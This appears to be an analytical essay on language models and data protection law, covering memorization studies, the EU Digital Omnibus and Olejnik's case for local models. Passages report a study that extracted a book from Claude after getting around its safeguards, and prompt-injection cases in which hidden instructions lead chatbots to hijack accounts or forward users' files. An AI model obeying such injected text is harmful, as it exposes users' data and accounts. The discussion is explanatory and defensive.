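Nolte, Finck and Meding go further than the EDPB in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* (2025). They start from the finding that most language models memorize some training data and can output it, word for word or in a more general form. They argue that if some of this data concerns an identifiable person, the model itself can be personal data. The rights of access, rectification and erasure would then apply to its contents, and anyone who publishes such a model for download would be distributing personal data.

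The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research group, disagreed in 2026, arguing that models are not databases. This is accurate, but the GDPR's definition of personal data does not depend on the format. If a model reliably outputs a woman's phone number, anyone who asks can get it, and it makes little difference to her that the number was not stored in a table. The objection is stronger against the remedies that Nolte and his co-authors want, because a right to have a model's internals corrected means little while nobody knows how to correct them reliably.

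### What researchers have recovered from models

Under the EDPB's test, a model's legal status depends partly on measuring how likely it is that personal data can be extracted from it. Researchers have known since 2021 that this likelihood is not always insignificant. That year Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 passages generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that 604 were memorized training text. Some contained the names, phone numbers and addresses of private people. In late 2023 Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 to recover more than 10,000 memorized passages from one of the models behind ChatGPT, and some of these also included contact details.

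Later studies measured how much of a known text a model retains. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues took short passages from books and calculated how likely a model was to produce the next 50 tokens exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of doing so for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but most models had not memorized most of the books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial systems. They recovered about 96% of the same book, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. They recovered 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but it had refused to continue, so this figure partly reflects the refusal and is a weaker measure of what the model had retained.

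These results count against the claim that models contain only relations between fragments, but they do not show that a model retains much about an ordinary person. Harry Potter appears on the web in many copies and quotations, while a vet in Toruń might appear on four pages. Morris and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They got this figure by training small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn and so can only be memorized. When they trained models on more ordinary text than the models could store, the models memorized less of each text and relied more on general patterns. A model therefore retains little of the average web page, although it may retain more of an unusual or often repeated one.

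Staufer's study is the closest to Olejnik's situation. He tested 15 models on facts about 200 people, checking whether each model rated the true answer as more likely than plausible false ones across different wordings of the question. Larger models did better, and models did better on people with a larger presence on the web. This is a weaker form of memorization than reciting a page, and a model can sometimes guess a nationality or a first language from a name. But it is closer to what people ask chatbots about each other, and it suggests that the answer to the EDPB's question may differ between a politician and a private citizen in the same model. The EDPB requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average is not enough.

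Olejnik complained that OpenAI had copied text about him, would not tell him what it had, and ran a product that made false statements about him. He did not claim that anyone could extract his data from ChatGPT. The extraction studies weaken one possible reply to his complaint, that data protection rights do not extend to the model itself. They do not help show that OpenAI had to correct the false paper. If anything, they are consistent with an ordinary explanation of the error, that the model had retained enough about Olejnik to get his field right but not his publications.

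### The Digital Omnibus

The law may change before any authority answers these questions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, part of which would rewrite the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if another organisation could identify them. The Commission says this would write existing case law into the statute. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that comments with the names replaced by codes may be personal data for the body that has the key but not for a company that receives them without it.

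The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in February 2026 that the change goes well beyond that judgment and would narrow the concept of personal data. They urged lawmakers not to adopt it. noyb makes the more practical objection that if the same file is personal data for one company and not for another, a person has to know what each company can find out before she knows whether she has any rights against it.

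This seems the better argument, at least for language models. The new definition would change little for a chatbot's answer that names Olejnik and describes his work, because anyone can tell who the answer is about. It could matter a good deal for the model's parameters. A developer might argue that it cannot tell which people its model has memorized anything about, so the model is not personal data for the developer, even if a skilled outsider could recover such data from it. Under Opinion 28/2024, the outsider's abilities also count.

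A further amendment would state that a company can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems, provided that people's interests do not outweigh it. It would also give people an unconditional right to object. The EDPB had already accepted in its 2024 opinion that legitimate interest can justify training in suitable cases, so companies would mainly gain certainty. The right to object would give Olejnik a clearer way to keep his data out of future models, but he would first have to get a company to find that data, which the Dutch complaint shows is hard.

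The proposal also deals with sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that end up in a training set despite efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove them, but if that took disproportionate effort, it could instead prevent them from appearing in the system's output. This resembles the filter that Gawronski suggested for errors, and it would let developers leave data inside a model with the EU's approval, as long as nobody sees them.

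Wróblewski told Witowski in January 2026 that he hoped UODO's opinions on the package would be important. In June, according to PPC Land, the Commission was still pushing for its changes to the definition and to the rules on AI training.

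## Olejnik's later warning about prompts and his case for local models

### Two undated posts

Olejnik's two posts on the privacy of prompts are undated. The warning about online inference, which means running a model on someone else's server, mentions the AI Act and the "23andMe saga", probably the genetic-testing company's bankruptcy in March 2025, although the company had also suffered a large data breach in 2023. The demonstration uses Qwen3, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025. Qwen's change log dates its first example of Qwen3 calling tools to 1 May 2025. On Olejnik's blog, the demonstration comes before a post that mentions the 2025 Nobel Prize, so he probably published it between May and late 2025, about two years after the complaint.

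Olejnik's later warning concerns the people who use systems like ChatGPT, whereas his 2023 complaint concerned a person ChatGPT had described. He writes that users type in passwords, medical data, intimate details and business data without clearly knowing where the information goes. Large providers can see these prompts, and so can smaller platforms that may have poor security or pass the text through several other services. He thinks people accept this because the benefits are immediate and the risks abstract. He recommends keeping the data on one's own machine, which doesn't depend on a company or an authority cooperating, as the access and correction he asked for in 2023 did.

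He adds that regulation, including the GDPR and the AI Act, "offers little protection" because privacy laws are outdated or poorly enforced. The slow progress of his own complaint supports his point about enforcement. But the GDPR gives people more control over their prompts than over training text. Even OpenAI's first reply to Olejnik in 2023 told him how to get a copy of his chats. He also relies on regulation at the end of the post, where he notes that organisations cannot send some data to remote servers for contractual, regulatory or national security reasons. Such regulation protects people, for example by keeping a hospital from pasting patients' records into a chatbot.

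### Who can read a prompt

Olejnik writes that users send prompts "in plain text". This is right about what happens once a prompt reaches the provider, which is the stage that matters for his argument, but misleading if it refers to the journey across the internet. Browsers and apps normally encrypt a prompt on its way to the provider, so the owner of a café's Wi-Fi cannot read it. The provider's server then decrypts the prompt because the model needs the actual words. From that point the provider can read it, as can anyone who breaks into the server.

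An intermediary can usually read the prompt as well. In 2025 Willison tried a new Qwen model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to companies hosting the model, because its files came to about 150GB. Anyone could download the model, but people who used it through OpenRouter still sent their prompts to OpenRouter and a hosting company.

Encrypted traffic can also reveal information about prompts. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) showed that some techniques for speeding up a model change the timing and size of data packets in ways that depend on the text. Somebody watching the network can learn sensitive information from these patterns without decrypting the traffic. Expert Insights' *Snoopers Could Guess What You Ask ChatGPT About By Monitoring API Traffic* describes a similar attack by McDonald and Or, who tried to detect questions about money laundering. OpenAI, Mistral,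 Microsoft and xAI introduced mitigations after the researchers reported the problem in June 2025. The attack guesses the topic of a prompt, which is far less than the provider can see.

### Whether the assurances have held

Companies often promise not to train on users' data, but Olejnik objects that users can hardly verify this and that policies can change. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) has the best collection of evidence. Anthropic used to promise not to train on consumers' chats unless they explicitly reported them to the company. In September 2025 it began using chats unless people opted out, and extended retention from 30 days to five years for those who did not. Business customers kept their protections. Even a user who opts out can hand over a conversation by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, since both OpenAI and Anthropic treat feedback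 as permission to use it.

A provider may also be unable to keep its promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including ones that users had deleted, because of a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*. OpenAI had told users that it normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but for several months it could not do so. The obligation to preserve new chats ended that September. Business customers with a zero-retention agreement were exempt, which suggests that the safest promise is to store nothing.

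Mireshghallah and Li also mention more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok that became public when search engines indexed shared links. This was a different failure, because the users had chosen to create the links, though many presumably meant them for a friend. The two researchers also count more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details on criminal markets. Thieves often collect passwords with malware on the victim's computer, and the same malware could read a local model's chat history.

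None of these incidents shows a company secretly training on chats it had promised not to use. They support Olejnik's more modest claims that policies change and that users lose control of what they send. The lack of a known violation is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider would find one very hard to detect.

### The anonymization demonstration

The demonstration in Olejnik's second post connects a local Qwen3 model to a masking program through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, according to Bansal's *Building privacy-safe MCP servers*. A language model can only generate text, so it needs another program to read a file or look up an appointment. In an example from Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP*, an MCP server for a calendar offers the chatbot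 tools such as "retrieve events" and "create event".

In Olejnik's demonstration, the server offers one tool that masks personal details and another that scores how risky a text is. Olejnik describes the process as follows:

1. The client program connects to the server, which sends it a list of the tools and the input each one needs.
2. The user enters some text, and Qwen3 decides whether to call a tool.
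3. The server runs the chosen tool and returns the result.
4. Qwen3 uses the result to write its answer.

The tools themselves contain no AI. They look for fixed patterns, such as the sequence of digits in a card number.

His main example is a message from Cecille that gives an email address at europa.eu, a phone number and a credit card number. The answer keeps "Hi, I'm Cecille" and replaces the other details with placeholders. The replacement email ends in ".com" although the original ended in ".eu", so the tool seems to insert a fixed string rather than mask the address character by character.

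Because the name is still there, the text may still be personal data. A first name alone identifies hardly anyone, but a colleague who knows that Cecille sent the message can tell whom it concerns. Olejnik writes in *Pseudonymisation* that anonymization "irreversibly removes the ability to link data to an individual", and the result falls short of that standard. He also warns there that combinations of ordinary details, such as age and region, can identify someone after the name is removed. The tool would probably find nothing to mask in a message about a vet in Toruń who had surgery in May.

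His other example shows the same limit. Given the text "kitty 111", Qwen3 first generated reasoning about whether "Kitty" might be a name and "111" part of a phone number. It then called the scoring tool, which returned a risk of 0 out of 10. The model's final answer was that the text contained no personal information. The possible name was worth checking, but the scoring tool had no way to check it.

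Olejnik acknowledges that the patterns are "basic" and that a real system would need to detect more. In his notes to the code, *Privacy MCP Demo*, which he published under the account name lknik, he calls the method "simple masking" and warns against using it in production.

The design has a weakness that a better list of patterns would not fix: the model decides whether to call the masking tool, and if it doesn't, nothing gets masked. In June 2026, *Prompt injection takes Instagram AI bot*, published in Olejnik's newsletter TechLetters, described how attackers got Meta's support chatbot to link other people's accounts to new email addresses. It called "using LLM as a security boundary" a basic mistake. By that standard, a real version should run the masking program on every text, whatever the model generates.

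The purpose of the masking is also unclear when the model is already local, since Qwen3 has to read the original message anyway. Masking would be useful if the text were then sent somewhere else. *MemPrivacy 4B RL* (2026) describes a small model on the user's device that replaces private details with labelled placeholders, sends the masked text to a more powerful online model, and restores the details when the answer comes back. The online model still receives any private details the small model misses, and users may not notice them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a language model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

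### What a local model costs and protects

Olejnik estimates that running local models requires some technical skill and a powerful computer with at least 64GB of memory. The model he chose helps explain the figure, since it has about 30 billion parameters, each stored in roughly eight bits (one byte), and so takes up some 30GB by itself. Smaller models needed much less even then. In spring 2025 Willison found that Qwen3-8B could summarise short articles and write simple database queries in 4 to 5GB.

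The choice of local models has improved since. Kotra's *Running MCP Fully Local* (2026) shows a two-billion-parameter model completing all five tool-calling tasks in an average of seven seconds. KDnuggets' *Building Local AI Systems* recommends a Qwen model that has 35 billion parameters but uses only three billion at each step. This makes it faster, though the computer still has to store all 35 billion. Willison (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter model on his laptop to interpret the raw parameters of another model, a task researchers had just demonstrated with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

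Olejnik's statement that local models are not yet practical for most users now seems too pessimistic for simple tasks such as summarising a letter. For harder work, people still give up quality or speed. The strongest commercial models cannot be downloaded, and the largest open ones do not fit on a laptop. Practical 365's *Practical AI make your LLM local with Jan* reports a wait of about a minute for an answer that used an MCP tool on a Mac mini, much longer than with an online model.

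Olejnik says that a local model offers "100% privacy". That is a fair description of a model that runs offline on a secure computer, but using tools can compromise that privacy. He explains in his notes how to put the tool server on a different machine, and text sent to that server leaves the user's computer. Bansal reports that by mid-2025 security researchers had found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the public internet, and that all 119 they tested accepted requests without checking who had sent them.

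Tools can also expose a local model to hostile text. If the model can read web pages and send email, a page could contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's tax return, and the model might follow it. In *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers*, Olejnik describes such attacks on online assistants and concludes that "any ingested input can be mistaken for trusted commands". The danger comes from what the model can read and do, so running the model on a laptop does not remove it.

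For people who need a stronger model than their computer can run, confidential computing is probably the most promising alternative. The provider runs the model in a protected part of the processor that encrypts its memory, which should prevent the provider's staff from reading the prompts. Before sending anything, the user's device uses a signed statement from the hardware to check that the expected program is running. This partly answers Olejnik's objection that users cannot verify a company's promises. Users still have to trust the chip maker, and an expert has to check that the program doesn't keep copies of the prompts.

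Other server-side protections are weaker. Some schemes give the server only scrambled versions of the numbers that a model computes from a prompt. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from such numbers almost perfectly, and their attack still worked against several methods of shuffling them or adding noise. OA Chat, which its developers discussed on a Brave podcast, instead tries to stop the provider from linking a chat to a person. That helps with a general medical question, but not if the user pastes in a letter with her name on it.

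### People who are not the user

Local models can protect some people who never use them. If a manager uses a local model to summarise a complaint about an employee, no AI company receives the employee's data. But a local model doesn't protect someone whose data were in its training text, because the developer collected that text before anyone downloaded the model. If someone asks a local model about Marta Zielińska, the invented vet in Toruń, it can generate the same false claim about a fine, even without an internet connection.

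A person whom a model describes may even be worse off when the model runs locally. OpenAI can filter ChatGPT's answers for all its users, but a developer cannot filter a model that thousands of people have already copied to their own computers. She also won't know who is asking about her, and the GDPR does not apply to people who use a model for purely personal purposes. Olejnik's advice to use local models protects a user's questions, but it would not have helped him correct the paper that ChatGPT invented.

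He has described another drawback of this lack of oversight. The privacy he recommends to ordinary users also protects propagandists. In *AI Propaganda Factories*, Olejnik (2025) ran Qwen3 and other models on a powerful laptop and had them argue in the voices of fixed political characters. He points out that a company can detect such a campaign on its own servers and shut it down, while a local model is largely hidden from outsiders.

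Mireshghallah and Li share his view that privacy goes far beyond what a model has memorized. They classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorization or with cryptographic protection against direct leaks of chats. Olejnik's worry about who can read a prompt therefore falls partly within the well-studied topics. Less than 8% of the papers covered leaks through AI agents, the inference of personal traits from harmless text, or the collection of scattered facts about someone.

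Like Olejnik, the two researchers recommend keeping data local where possible, but this helps little when somebody else is using the model. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code, which it could do even if the owner had never typed a prompt. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions. In Northeastern Global News' *Five ways LLMs expose your personal data* (2025), Li calls this kind of collection potentially the most dangerous of the five risks because it requires no technical skill.
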